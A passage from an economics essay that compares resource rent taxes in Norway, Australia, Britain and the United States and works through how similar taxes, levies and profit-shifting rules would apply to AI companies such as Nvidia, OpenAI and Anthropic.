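| Norway, petroleum, 1975 | 25% at first, now 71.8% | A lower rate and better deductions in 1986, a higher uplift in 2020 | NOK 374 billion in 2025, including company tax | Yes |
| United States, oil, 1980 | Up to 70% | Lower rates and exemptions | $80 billion gross, against $393 billion forecast | No, repealed in 1988 |
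| Australia, mining, 2010 | 40% proposed, 22.5% enacted | Lower rate, fewer minerals, market-value starting base | A$340 million in two years | No, repealed in 2014 |
| Queensland, coal, 2022 | Top band of 40% | Nothing | Over A$10 billion in the best year, including older bands | Yes |
| Britain, oil and gas, 2022 | 25% at first, now 38% | A price floor | About £6.2 billion in two years | Yes, until March 2030 at the latest |
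| Norway, salmon, 2022 | 40% proposed, 25% enacted | Lower rate, larger exemption | NOK 868 million for 2023 | Yes |
| Australia, gas exports, 2026 | 25% proposed | Government refusal | None | Never enacted |

Opponents stopped two of the seven proposals, the RSPT and the gas export tax, although a weaker tax followed the RSPT. Six contests produced a tax, and in four of them the industry won a lower rate or a narrower base, either before the tax began or later. Two of the six taxes are no longer in force. These counts are not odds, because the cases were chosen for their good records. A random sample would include taxes that ministers abandoned privately after hearing from the industry, which leave almost no record.

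All four surviving taxes fall on something that companies cannot move and may use only with the state's permission, but so did the repealed taxes on Australian iron ore and American oil, so that can't fully explain why the four survived. The taxes differ more clearly in how much they raise. Both repealed taxes were raising almost nothing when legislators abolished them, so repeal cost the budget little. Queensland's royalty and Norway's petroleum tax raise money that any new government would have to replace, and rival parties in both places have accepted them. Britain's levy also had the support of governments of both main parties, at least until Badenoch's promise.

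These contests partly determine how much revenue a tax raises, and that revenue in turn affects how they end. When an industry wins a generous deduction, the government loses less revenue by abolishing the tax later, as happened with the MRRT. Norway's salmon tax is now in a similar position. It raises less than a quarter of what the government expected, and if the Storting abolishes the price council, the largest companies will again set the price on which they are taxed.

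## Where AI profits arise and whether they can move abroad

A rent tax on OpenAI and Anthropic would raise almost nothing at first, because both companies have so far made losses or small profits. The American oil tax and Australia's MRRT were also raising almost nothing by the time they ended. The largest profits that clearly come from AI have gone to Nvidia, which designs the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic may earn large rents later, but by then they may be able to book much of the profit in countries that tax it lightly.

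### Who earns the profit

Several kinds of company share what customers spend on AI. Nvidia sells chips to cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which install them in data centres and rent out the computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent that power to train and run their models, and other companies build products on top of the models. Google does most of these things itself.

Nvidia earned $123 billion before tax in the United States in its latest full year, according to *Nvidia's Tax Bill Shows It's Not Just Zero-Tax Corporations* (Gardner 2026), an article from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a left-leaning think tank. If investors require 10 per cent a year, Nvidia would need to have invested $1.2 trillion for that to be a normal return, and it has spent far less on its business in its entire history. Some of the excess is quasi-rent, a return on years of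 chip development before demand took off, but most is probably rent.

The table shows the latest annual US profits of Nvidia and four other large technology companies, with the federal tax they paid.

| Company | US profit before tax ($ billion) | Federal income tax paid, as a share of profit | Tax saved compared with the 21% rate ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 141 | 7.9% | 18.4 |
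| Nvidia | 123 | 15.5% | 6.8 |
| Microsoft | about 100 | 2.4% | 18.7 |
| Amazon | about 89 | 1.4% | 17.4 |
| Meta | about 79 | 3.6% | 13.7 |

The tax savings come from ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026). The profits of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are each company's saving divided by the gap between the 21 per cent federal rate and the rate it paid. These companies earned much of their profits from advertising, shopping and office software, so the figures do not measure their rent from AI. But they show that Google could pay a large tax on exceptional profits today if the tax did not have to separate AI from search.

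OpenAI has not filed public accounts, but the writer Ed Zitron reported its audited results for 2025 and the *Financial Times* verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion, its costs as $34 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers.

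Anthropic's accounts are more recent and much healthier. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. In the second quarter the company had made an operating profit of $974 million. The third-quarter loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 per cent of its revenue. Investors would count that as rent only after the company had earned back its earlier losses plus a normal return.

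Much of Anthropic's revenue goes to its suppliers. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, or 48 cents of every dollar of revenue. It spent only $482 million on its own equipment in the first half of the year because it rents most of what it uses. Its contracts with Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX and others are worth $630 billion, and it must pay 70 per cent of that even if it never uses the capacity. By November its total spending commitments had reached $895 billion.

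Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than computing power under its long contracts. Sellers of scarce computing power therefore seem to be collecting part of the rent. Customers also gain from price cuts and discounts, which reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Both gains could shrink. If chip supply catches up with demand, computing will get cheaper, and the model companies will keep the savings unless rivals force them to pass them on.

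Much less is public about the companies that build products on other firms' models, because most are private. Anthropic had 11,900 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025, but its accounts don't include what those customers earn from using its models.

### How little tax the companies pay

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI now owe no federal corporate income tax because of their losses, which will also reduce their tax later. If OpenAI could deduct all of its 2025 operating loss from future profits, it would save $4.4 billion at the 21 per cent rate.

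The profitable companies pay little for other reasons. *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes* (Gardner, 2026) calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla together paid 4.9 per cent of their $315 billion in US profits in tax in 2025, and attributes much of the saving to the tax law Congress passed that year. The law lets companies deduct the cost of equipment in the year they buy it, which mostly postpones tax. Thomson Reuters reports that some companies also used a new immediate deduction for research. Congress had intended a separate minimum tax to collect at least 15 per cent of the profits that large companies report to shareholders, but in February 2026 the government changed how some companies calculate those profits, which lowered their tax again.

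Michel, in *Did 88 Corporations Really Pay No Income Tax on Billions of Profits?*, objects that ITEP's method compares tax with the profits companies report to shareholders, which follow different rules from tax returns. This is a good reason not to treat a low rate in one year as proof of avoidance, but it doesn't change how much tax the government received. The Congressional Budget Office expects $404 billion in corporate taxes and $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government, so the government still relies far more on workers' wages than on company profits.

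### Why a profit tax may raise too little at first

Some politicians want an AI tax to compensate workers whom AI replaces. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) finds that a tax on AI profits alone could not do this in the early years, even if one company had a monopoly.

In their model, people make AI without chips or data centres. Engineers can build AI or work elsewhere. Replaceable workers do jobs that AI can also do. A third group, such as nurses, does neither, but the authors leave it out of their main simulation. That simulation has one unit of engineers and one unit of replaceable workers. If a share x of the engineers build AI, and each produces as much as A replaceable workers could, the output of the rest of the economy is

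Y = √((1 + Ax)(1 − x)).

Before AI, x is 0, output is 1 and each group earns half of it. AI becomes worth using once A is above 1. The monopolist then chooses x to maximize its profit, knowing that its choice affects wages. The model gives these results, as percentages of output before AI.

| AI productivity (A) | Monopolist's profit | Replaceable workers' loss of wages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 8% |
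| 5.9 | 19% | 19% |
| 10 | 32% | 24% |

When A is 2, a government that took almost all of the monopolist's profit could replace less than two fifths of the lost wages. The profit is small at first because the monopolist earns a thin margin on a small quantity. But competition from AI cuts the pay of every replaceable worker, including those who keep their jobs. The profit is enough to cover the lost wages only when AI is nearly six times as productive as it was when companies first found it worth using.

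Jackson and Kanik find that a tax on the engineers could pay for the compensation at every stage, because engineers' wages rise by more than replaceable workers' wages fall. This fits the Anthropic accounts, which suggest that suppliers can profit from AI before the model companies do. Nvidia's profits are another early source of tax revenue, but Jackson and Kanik's model has no chipmakers.

The figure of 5.9 depends on the numbers Jackson and Kanik chose and doesn't correspond to a particular year. Their model makes two assumptions that favor the tax. The monopolist spends nothing in advance, so its entire profit is rent, and it cannot move that profit abroad.

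### What stays and what can leave

An oil field cannot leave the country that taxes it. Most of an AI company's value, however, lies in its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), its patents, its brand and its staff's knowledge. Anyone with access can copy the weights to another country, but a company can move its profits without doing so, by selling the rights to the weights to a subsidiary abroad and paying that subsidiary to use them.

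Suppose British customers pay an AI company's London subsidiary £100 million, and its staff and servers in Britain cost £40 million. The subsidiary owes £15 million in tax on its £60 million profit at Britain's 25 per cent rate. If it also pays a sister company abroad £55 million for the right to use the model, its profit falls to £5 million and its tax to £1.25 million. A 40 per cent rent tax that allowed the same deduction would collect £2 million instead of £24 million.

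Tax law generally requires companies in the same group to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay. Norway could enforce that rule for oil by setting an official price, because oil companies sell similar crude to unrelated buyers every day. Anthropic and OpenAI do not sell the weights of their best models to anyone, so a tax inspector has no market price to compare with the £55 million.

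Data centres are tied to their location, but less firmly than oil fields are. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80 per cent of a data centre's cost. Advanced chips go out of date in two or three years, while the building lasts for 15 to 30. If a country taxed data centres heavily, it would keep the buildings and power lines, but the owners could install the next generation of chips elsewhere.

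Customers are the most reliable basis for taxing AI profits, because a British law firm that uses AI stays in Britain whoever supplies it. A company's legal residence is only partly reliable. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Delaware corporation with offices in San Francisco, and US law treats any company incorporated in an American state as American. Other rules make it hard for an existing company to move its legal residence abroad while keeping the same shareholders. The founders of a new company, however, can incorporate it wherever they like.

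Technology companies already move profits abroad. The Fair Tax Foundation, a British campaign group, criticised Amazon for booking a large part of its British income in Luxembourg, according to TechSpot. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, expect AI companies to do the same if governments let them.

### A simulation of Britain

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates a country that buys its AI from abroad, with 2,000 people, a business sector, a government and a foreign sector. Over 600 periods, robots take over most routine work and AI takes over most office work. A foreign company owns the AI and charges more for it than it costs to supply. Wossnig sets this extra charge, the rent, at a quarter of the value that office work and AI produce together, or about 13 per cent of national output. British businesses pay the rent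 as a licence fee and deduct it from their taxable profits.

He then compares taxes. The revenue in the table includes ordinary corporate tax.

| Policy | Revenue (% of output) | Share of Britain's capital that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on the licence fee as it leaves, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
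| No special tax, 80% of AI servers abroad | 0.0 | 69% |

In Wossnig's model, corporate tax raises nothing because competition removes the profit on ordinary capital and the fee removes the rest. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the fee is deductible, so it is not evidence that British corporate tax would fail this badly. The model's comparison between moving servers and moving profits on paper is more useful. Moving most of the servers abroad leaves the levy's revenue unchanged at 3.7 per cent. But if the owner can shift its profits on paper, at a rate Wossnig bases on studies of multinational companies, the yield of a combined package of taxes falls from about 7.6 to 5.3 per cent of output.

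To raise 3.7 per cent of output, the 10 per cent levy has to fall on about 37 per cent of output, which is nearly three times the rent. It therefore works more like a royalty than a rent tax. When Wossnig lets the owner respond to a levy by supplying less AI, long-run output falls to about 78 per cent of its untaxed level. Revenue still rises with the rate up to 40 per cent, the highest he tried.

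The figures for foreign ownership are the least reliable. In the basic model, the foreign owner can spend its British income only on British assets, so it gradually buys them up. If it spends all that income on British goods instead, it ends up owning none of the capital, but Britain invests less and its output is about 30 per cent lower.

Wossnig also assumes the size of the rent. He bases it on studies of how far American companies' prices exceed their costs, and accepts that the rent is expected in the future, since the model companies were losing money when he wrote. He thinks it could double if AI companies gain pricing power. It could also vanish if free models, such as those from China's DeepSeek, are good enough to replace paid ones. Foreign ownership would then fall without any tax, and the British government would have no rent to collect.

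### What countries that buy AI can tax

A government could copy Wossnig's most effective policy and tax licence fees paid abroad, but most rich countries have signed treaties that cap such taxes well below 30 per cent. The treaty between Britain and the United States generally sets the rate at zero.

Several countries have adopted digital services taxes, which fall on revenue from local users because revenue is harder to move than profit. Britain has charged 2 per cent since 2020 on large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces. It would probably have to widen the tax to reach companies that sell access to AI models. Another flaw of revenue taxes is that they can fall on companies that are losing money. A 2 per cent charge on all of Anthropic's third-quarter sales would have cost it $340 million, although it made an operating loss that quarter.

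The United States regards digital services taxes as discrimination against its companies. In 2021 it announced tariffs of 25 per cent on some goods from Britain and five other countries that had adopted them, then suspended the tariffs during negotiations. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital tax, and Canada dropped the tax within days. Britain still has its tax, but a new levy aimed at American AI companies would probably start another dispute.

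The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, designed an alternative that comes closer to taxing rent. *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, from Windfall Trust, a non-profit that studies AI's economic effects, explains the plan. The countries where the largest companies' customers live could tax a quarter of those companies' residual profit, which is any profit above 10 per cent of revenue.

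Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $30 billion on worldwide revenue of $100 billion, of which $5 billion comes from Britain. Under the OECD plan, its residual profit is the $20 billion above a 10 per cent margin, and the countries where it sells may tax a quarter of that, or $5 billion. Britain supplies 5 per cent of the revenue, so it may tax $250 million, which raises $62.5 million at 25 per cent. Britain's existing digital tax, if it applied, would raise $100 million from the same sales. The OECD plan would yield nothing from a company whose margin stayed below 10 per cent, however large the rent its suppliers earned. More than 140 countries joined the talks, but US objections have stalled the plan.

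Countries are now applying a second OECD plan, which sets a minimum tax of 15 per cent for companies with revenue of at least €750 million. If one country taxes a company below that rate, others may collect the difference. American multinationals, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, are exempt from these top-up charges, but a country can still charge them the minimum on profits they book within its borders. Ireland, for example, can tax an American company's Irish profits at 15 per cent. Britain cannot collect the difference when an American company books profits from British customers in a country with no tax.

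### The American advantage

The United States is better placed to tax AI rent than the countries that buy from its companies. Windfall Trust reports that Google pays more than 80 per cent of its corporate tax in the United States but gets less than half of its revenue from American customers. US law also rewards companies for keeping their patents and software in the country by taxing some income from foreign sales at as little as 13 per cent. That rule saved six large technology companies $12 billion in 2024, according to TechSpot.

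When Wossnig assumes that the AI's owners live in the country he is modelling, the rent stays there and foreign ownership does not grow, but wealth inequality is higher because the rent goes to shareholders. Britain could use a wealth tax on these shareholders only if they lived in Britain, not in San Francisco.

A US rent tax would, however, give companies a much stronger reason to move profits abroad. The US rate is now 21 per cent, so booking $100 of profit in a country with a 15 per cent rate saves $6, ignoring any US tax on foreign profits. Suppose Congress added a 40 per cent rent tax that companies could deduct from their ordinary income. The US tax on $100 of rent would then be $40 + 0.21 × $60, or $52.60, and moving it would save $37.60. Wamhoff and colleagues favour bills that would raise US tax on American companies' lightly taxed foreign profits. Without such a rule, the rent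 tax would raise money only from rent that companies chose to keep in the United States.

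## A rent tax applied to a frontier AI company

Suppose an American AI company keeps all its profits in the United States, where a new tax could reach them. The tax's design would then determine whether it stopped the company from building its next model. A single hypothetical project is enough to compare the mining tax designs with those politicians have proposed for AI.

The project costs $30 billion for chips, research and staff. A year later, the model has a one in three chance of selling. If it sells, it brings in $180 billion against running costs of $60 billion, mostly for computing power, which leaves $120 billion. Otherwise the company shuts the model down and earns nothing. The average outcome is $40 billion a year from now, worth $36.4 billion today to investors who require a 10 per cent return. The project's expected rent is therefore $6.4 billion, the difference between that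 value and the $30 billion cost.

### Four levies on one project

Under a 40 per cent Brown tax, the government pays $12 billion of the cost at the start and takes $48 billion if the model sells. Investors put in the other $18 billion for a one-in-three chance of receiving $72 billion. Their expected payout is $24 billion, or $21.8 billion in present value, so the project is worth $3.8 billion to them.

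The other three levies all appear in some form on Ramzanali's list of ways to tax AI. A 40 per cent windfall tax on returns above 10 per cent, with no loss refund, amounts to a resource rent tax. It exempts $33 billion, which is the $30 billion invested plus a 10 per cent return, and takes 40 per cent of the other $87 billion. Investors keep $85.2 billion after a success and nothing after a failure. The average of $28.4 billion is worth $25.8 billion today, $4.2 billion less than they spent.

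A 5 per cent tax on receipts takes $9 billion of the $180 billion and leaves $111 billion. The average payoff is then $37 billion, worth $33.6 billion today, so investors gain $3.6 billion.

The last is an equity levy that investors know about from the start. If the model sells, the company must give the Treasury half its shares for nothing. Investors pay the whole $30 billion and keep $60 billion if the model succeeds. That payoff is worth $18.2 billion today on average, which leaves them with an expected loss of $11.8 billion.

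The table repeats the calculation with an even chance of success and gives the lowest odds at which each project would be worth starting.

| Levy | Value to investors at one in three ($ billion) | Value at one in two ($ billion) | Lowest odds worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 24.5 | 27.5% |
| 40% Brown tax | 3.8 | 14.7 | 27.5% |
| 40% windfall tax, no refund | −4.2 | 8.7 | 38.7% |
| 5% tax on receipts | 3.6 | 20.5 | 29.7% |
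| 50% equity levy | −11.8 | −2.7 | 55.0% |

The windfall tax result is the most sensitive to the assumed chance of success. The tax stops the project if that chance is one in three but not if it is one in two, and nobody, including the company, knows the odds for a new AI model that precisely. The Brown tax doesn't change the lowest chance of success that investors would accept. The equity levy deters them even when the model is as likely to succeed as to fail.

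The receipts tax looks almost as good as the Brown tax only because this model is so profitable when it sells. If running costs were $75 billion instead of $60 billion, the project would be worth $1.8 billion before tax and would lose investors $0.9 billion after it. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, calculate that a 4 per cent receipts tax can take 40 per cent of net income from a company with a 10 per cent profit margin and 200 per cent from one with a 2 per cent margin.

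The windfall tax fails because it has no refund. On average it would collect $11.6 billion, worth $10.5 billion today, from a project whose expected rent is $6.4 billion. If the government also paid the company 40 per cent of the $33 billion after a failure, the project would be worth $3.8 billion again, as under the Brown tax.

The missing refund would hurt large companies much less. A company running three such projects at once, with independent chances of success, can deduct its failures from its successes. It wastes the deductions only if all three fail, which happens 8 times in 27. Together, the three projects are worth $0.8 billion to it after the windfall tax, but they would be worth −$12.5 billion in total to three separate companies with one project each. Google could therefore go ahead where three new companies would not. A company that trains one model after another falls somewhere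 in between, because it can use this year's loss later if it survives.

The equity levy does the most damage because the government contributes nothing. If the Treasury paid $15 billion for its half of the project, the levy would become a 50 per cent Brown tax and investors would gain $3.2 billion. The levy's supporters count the lack of a government contribution as an advantage. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, Avi-Yonah (2026) cites Polcz and Bearer-Friend's point that the shares would cost the Treasury nothing, unlike the government's investment in the chipmaker Intel.

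### A levy nobody expected

Suppose instead that Congress takes half the shares after the model has succeeded. The levy takes $60 billion from investors, but the company has already spent the $30 billion and cannot get it back. It will keep serving customers because they still pay three times what it costs to serve them.

The cost comes with the next project. Let q be the chance, in investors' minds, that the government will do the same to the next success. The next project is then worth, in billions of dollars,

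(120 − 60q)/(3 × 1.1) − 30 = 6.4 − 18.2q.

This reaches zero when q is 35 per cent. Investors go ahead with a project like this one only if q is lower, and even then they give up some less promising ones. A surprise windfall tax takes $34.8 billion from a success instead of $60 billion, so they would tolerate up to a 60 per cent chance of it being imposed.

A government would struggle to persuade investors that it will impose a levy only once, because raising $60 billion with no visible harm is a good reason to do it again. Investors do tolerate some surprise taxes. Korinek and Lockwood note that an unexpected rise in a consumption tax is a hidden levy on existing wealth, and governments raise such taxes without stopping people from saving. In 1975, Norway taxed oilfields that companies had already found, and the companies kept investing, but Norway later built up a record of sharing their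 losses.

Sanders's bill would surprise only companies that are already large. Under the U.S. Senate text, any company whose AI receipts pass $200 million in a later year would also owe half its shares, so q is close to 100 per cent for a new company.

The bill would also change how companies pay for new models, because a taxed company would have to give the Treasury a matching share whenever it issues one. Suppose a company that the Treasury already half owns raises the $30 billion by selling new shares. The Treasury's matching shares give it half of the new money, or $15 billion, at the expense of the existing private owners. After counting their $3.2 billion half of the project's gain, those owners lose $11.8 billion, as in the table. If the company uses its past profits instead, the Treasury bears half the cost as a shareholder, and the private owners gain $3.2 billion. The levy would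 therefore be most costly for young companies that have to sell shares, and least costly for those that can fund models from their profits.

### How close American company tax already comes

Since 2025, US law has let companies deduct the cost of equipment immediately, a rule that IRS guidance (2026) describes as permanent. The same law restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States. For a company with plenty of other profit, the 21 per cent company tax now works much like a 21 per cent Brown tax. If the whole $30 billion qualifies, the deduction saves the company $6.3 billion at the start, and the government takes $25.2 billion after a success. The project is then worth $5.0 billion to the company, 79 per cent of its value before tax.

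A company with no other profit gets no tax saving when it invests, and carries the $30 billion deduction forward without interest. If the project succeeds, the company pays 21 per cent of $90 billion, or $18.9 billion, and keeps $101.1 billion. The expected payoff is worth $30.6 billion today, only $0.6 billion more than the investment. The existing tax takes $5.7 billion of this company's expected rent, compared with $1.3 billion of the established company's.

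This changes the conclusion about the receipts tax. For the newcomer, a 5 per cent receipts tax on top of company tax, and deductible from it, would leave the project worth −$1.5 billion. A 40 per cent Brown tax on top of company tax would leave it worth $0.4 billion, so the company would still go ahead.

Interest is the other main difference from a Brown tax. Michel argues that immediate deduction is no subsidy, since companies also deduct wages as they pay them. That is right when shareholders provide the money, but not when a company borrows it and also deducts the interest. Suppose a company borrows $30 billion at 5 per cent for equipment that earns $31.5 billion a year later, so there is no rent. Deducting the equipment saves $6.3 billion in tax now, which is offset by $6.6 billion of tax on the receipts a year later, worth $6.3 billion today. Deducting the $1.5 billion of interest saves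 another $0.3 billion, so the government subsidises an investment that earns no rent.

The law limits this deduction to 30 per cent of earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law*. The limit hardly affects most corporations, but an AI company with no earnings cannot deduct its net interest until it starts earning. The limit therefore favours established companies, as the treatment of losses does.

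The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates how much of the return on a barely worthwhile investment goes to tax, for a corporation with a typical mix of debt and shares. The rate is 3.3 per cent for equipment, 22.1 per cent for commercial buildings and −47.2 per cent for research, which also earns a tax credit. Companies can immediately deduct the cost of factories and refineries, but must write off data centre buildings over 39 years. The slower write-off makes only a modest difference to the tax on a data centre, because chips and other equipment make up most of its cost.

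*Investment Expensing Without Tax Credits or Interest Deductibility* (Occhino 2025) finds that these rates would be equal if Congress kept the immediate deduction and abolished the interest deduction and the investment credits. If Congress also refunded losses, the company tax would be very close to a Brown tax, and Congress could tax rent more heavily by raising the rate.

Some senators want instead to withdraw the immediate deduction from data centres. Lautz and his colleagues estimate that Senator Warner's version would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 but lose $1.1 billion in 2036, because companies would still get their deductions, only later. Congress's estimators put the cost of granting the deduction at $363 billion over ten years for equipment and $141 billion for research, but Brosy's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* points out that much of that is tax companies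 will pay later.

### The starting base

Anyone drafting a rent tax now would have to decide what companies may deduct for models they have already built. Australia's RSPT let companies deduct the book value of their existing assets, while the MRRT let them deduct the market value, which eliminated most of the revenue. The table applies a 40 per cent tax to the hypothetical company just after its success, when $120 billion is still to come.

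| What the company may deduct | Deduction ($ billion) | Tax ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Book value, if the books give the model no value | 0 | 48.0 |
| The cost of this project plus 10% | 33 | 34.8 |
| The cost of three attempts plus 10% | 99 | 8.4 |
| Market value | 120 | 0 |

Book value is a poor measure for AI because accountants write off most research spending as it occurs, so a successful model may hardly appear in the books. A tax meant to fall only on rent should count the cost of three attempts, since one success takes three attempts on average. But if three different companies made those attempts, the winner has no receipts for what its rivals spent on the failed ones.

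A government could avoid the choice by exempting existing models and taxing only new ones, with full deductions for new spending. This would have been expensive in mining, because Australia might have waited a decade for net revenue from new mines. An AI model may be out of date within a year or two, so exempting existing models would soon cost little. The company would keep some advantages that outlast a model, such as its customers and brand.

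The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, which sets out Wyden's receipts tax, would reduce the tax in proportion to the share of a data centre's equipment that is old. If a data centre has $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, the operator gets 20 per cent off the tax. The largest operators would not get this relief, and for everyone else it would shrink as they replaced old chips.

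### The boundary and the price of computing

Australia drew the boundary of its mining tax at the mine gate, before the railway and the port, and then had to estimate a price for ore that nobody sold there. In a company such as Google, the equivalent point is where the cloud business supplies computing power to the AI unit.

Sanders's bill would deal with this by breaking the companies up. The separated AI company could not own, lend to or share a director with any business outside AI, and no such business could own it. But someone would still have to decide which data centres count as AI businesses. The bill counts a data centre as one if it draws more than 20 megawatts and has racks that use a very large amount of power or are liquid-cooled, even if it runs no AI. Warner's bill would instead test whether at least 20 per cent of a data centre's use is for AI, but Lautz and his colleagues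 complain that it doesn't explain how to measure this.

Australia's mining tax treated each mine as a separate project. That would work badly for AI, because research for one model feeds into the next, and a company could not deduct a failed model's costs from a successful model's profits. Taxing all of a company's AI work together would be easier to enforce and would reduce the need for refunds.

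If the company kept both its cloud business and its AI unit, it could shift profit between them. Suppose the cloud business charges the AI unit $80 billion for computing power that it would sell to outsiders for $60 billion. The AI unit's rent tax falls by $8 billion, and the cloud business pays only ordinary company tax on the extra $20 billion of profit. Norway's salmon farmers could do the same by selling their fish to a sister company below the market price.

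A tax on data centre receipts gives companies the opposite incentive, to charge their own AI units too little. The Senate Finance Committee staff propose taxing the largest operators on their actual receipts or a minimum amount, whichever is higher. The minimum would be the sum of a data centre's running expenses, part of the cost of its buildings and equipment, and a profit margin typical of technology companies. The rule would also cover a data centre that sold more than half its services to a single customer spending at least, say, $2 billion a year. A rent tax on the AI unit could use a similar formula to set a maximum price for data centre services.

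But when computing power is scarce, the market price is well above cost. Suppose the computing costs $45 billion to supply, including a normal return, and outsiders would pay $60 billion. Under a price cap based on cost, Google could deduct only $45 billion, while Anthropic, renting the same amount from Amazon, could deduct $60 billion. Google would pay $6 billion more in rent tax for doing the same thing. If both deducted the market price, they would pay the same tax, but the $15 billion of rent on computing would go untaxed unless the tax also covered cloud companies.

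Tax inspectors would at least have a market price for computing power, because cloud companies rent it to outsiders every day. Norway's official oil price suggests this part of the problem is manageable.

### Staff paid in shares

Ergas and his colleagues objected to the RSPT partly because the state would not share costs such as a manager's extra effort. The MRRT dealt with this roughly, by exempting a quarter of every miner's profit as a reward for skill. Skill matters more in AI, and companies pay for much of it in shares, which do not show up in their cash flow.

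If companies could not deduct those shares from a 40 per cent rent tax, $1 million of pay would cost the owners $600,000 in cash but the full $1 million in shares. That would hurt new companies, which pay in shares because they are short of cash. Letting companies deduct the shares' value when staff receive them would remove the bias, but it would also let rent leave the tax base as pay. A 40 per cent rent tax and the company tax would together take 52.6 per cent of rent that stayed in the company, while Michel gives the top federal rate on pay as 40.8 per cent. Founders would therefore save $11.80 in tax on every $100 of rent they took as pay, before counting any tax on shareholders.

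Sanders's levy has the opposite bias because it counts shares when staff receive them, even if the company promised them before the law. If the company gave staff $1 billion in new shares, the Treasury would receive an equal number and keep its half, so the private owners would bear the whole $1 billion. If the company paid staff $1 billion in cash instead, the Treasury would bear half.

### Paying for the failures

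If companies began nine projects like the imaginary one, a Brown tax would require the government to pay $108 billion at the start. On average, three projects would succeed and return $144 billion to the government a year later. But there is a 38 per cent chance that two or fewer would succeed, in which case taxpayers would lose money. The real risk is greater, because AI companies would tend to fail together if customers wanted less AI than investors hoped. The $108 billion is more than a quarter of the Congressional Budget Office's forecast for corporate income tax revenue in 2026.

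To protect its budget, Australia promised to pay its share of a mine's losses only when the mine closed, and miners valued that promise at less than its face value. Norway pays within a year, but it has a large fund to cover the cost and chooses which companies may drill. No government licenses companies to train AI models, so if one offered a 40 per cent refund, many software companies would label their ordinary payroll as AI research to claim it.

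A size threshold would keep most of those claims out, but it would also deny refunds to new companies in the years when they are most likely to fail. The MRRT's threshold did little harm because it spared small miners a tax that few of them would have owed. An AI company, however, might enter the tax only after it succeeded. Even if it could then deduct its past costs with 10 per cent interest, its investors would be back at −$4.2 billion, because the companies that failed would never have entered the tax.

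Without a threshold, the refunds would go to some of the most valuable private companies in the world. At a 40 per cent rate, OpenAI's 2025 operating loss would have entitled it to a refund of $8.4 billion.

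## Whether the AI industry can do what the miners did

Even a well-designed tax on AI rent would have to survive a campaign by the companies that would pay it. In 2010, Australia's miners had plenty of money and a believable threat to invest elsewhere, and the public associated mining with jobs and savings. The miners stayed united until the deal, and the government had an election coming. AI companies have more money, and they can warn that a tax would help China, an argument the miners didn't have. But many American voters dislike the AI industry, and the companies already disagree in public about how the government should treat them.

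### What money can buy

The miners' campaign cost A$22 million, about 0.2 per cent of the A$12 billion that the government expected the RSPT to raise in its first two years. The closest recent American contest was over Proposition 40, a one-time 5 per cent tax on the wealth of California's billionaires. Technology billionaires led the opposition, and *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026) reports that opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. The union behind the tax expected it to raise $100 billion, so the opponents' $378 million was about 0.4 per cent of the expected revenue.

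That is cheap for anyone who would owe the tax. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave more than $100 million to the campaign against it, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). A 5 per cent tax would take $100 million from a fortune of $2 billion, and Brin's fortune is many times larger. If AI companies spent the same 0.4 per cent of the $7 trillion that Sanders's bill might take, they would spend more than $25 billion, far more than any campaign could use.

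### Propositions 40 and 42

SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, a union, proposed the billionaire tax in October 2025 to make up for federal cuts to health care. According to the California Secretary of State's explanation to voters, anyone who was a billionaire and a California resident on 1 January 2026 would have owed, in 2027, 5 per cent of their net worth, with the option to pay over five years at extra cost. The tax would generally have exempted real estate, pensions and retirement accounts.

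Opponents argued that billionaires would leave the state and take their income tax with them. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the top 1 per cent of earners pay nearly half of California's personal income tax, and that many technology executives had already moved assets to other states or threatened to. Brin and his co-founder Larry Page were among those who began cutting ties with the state. The tax used a past residence date to try to stop people from avoiding it by moving, but the California Budget Center, a research group, expected a court challenge to that date.

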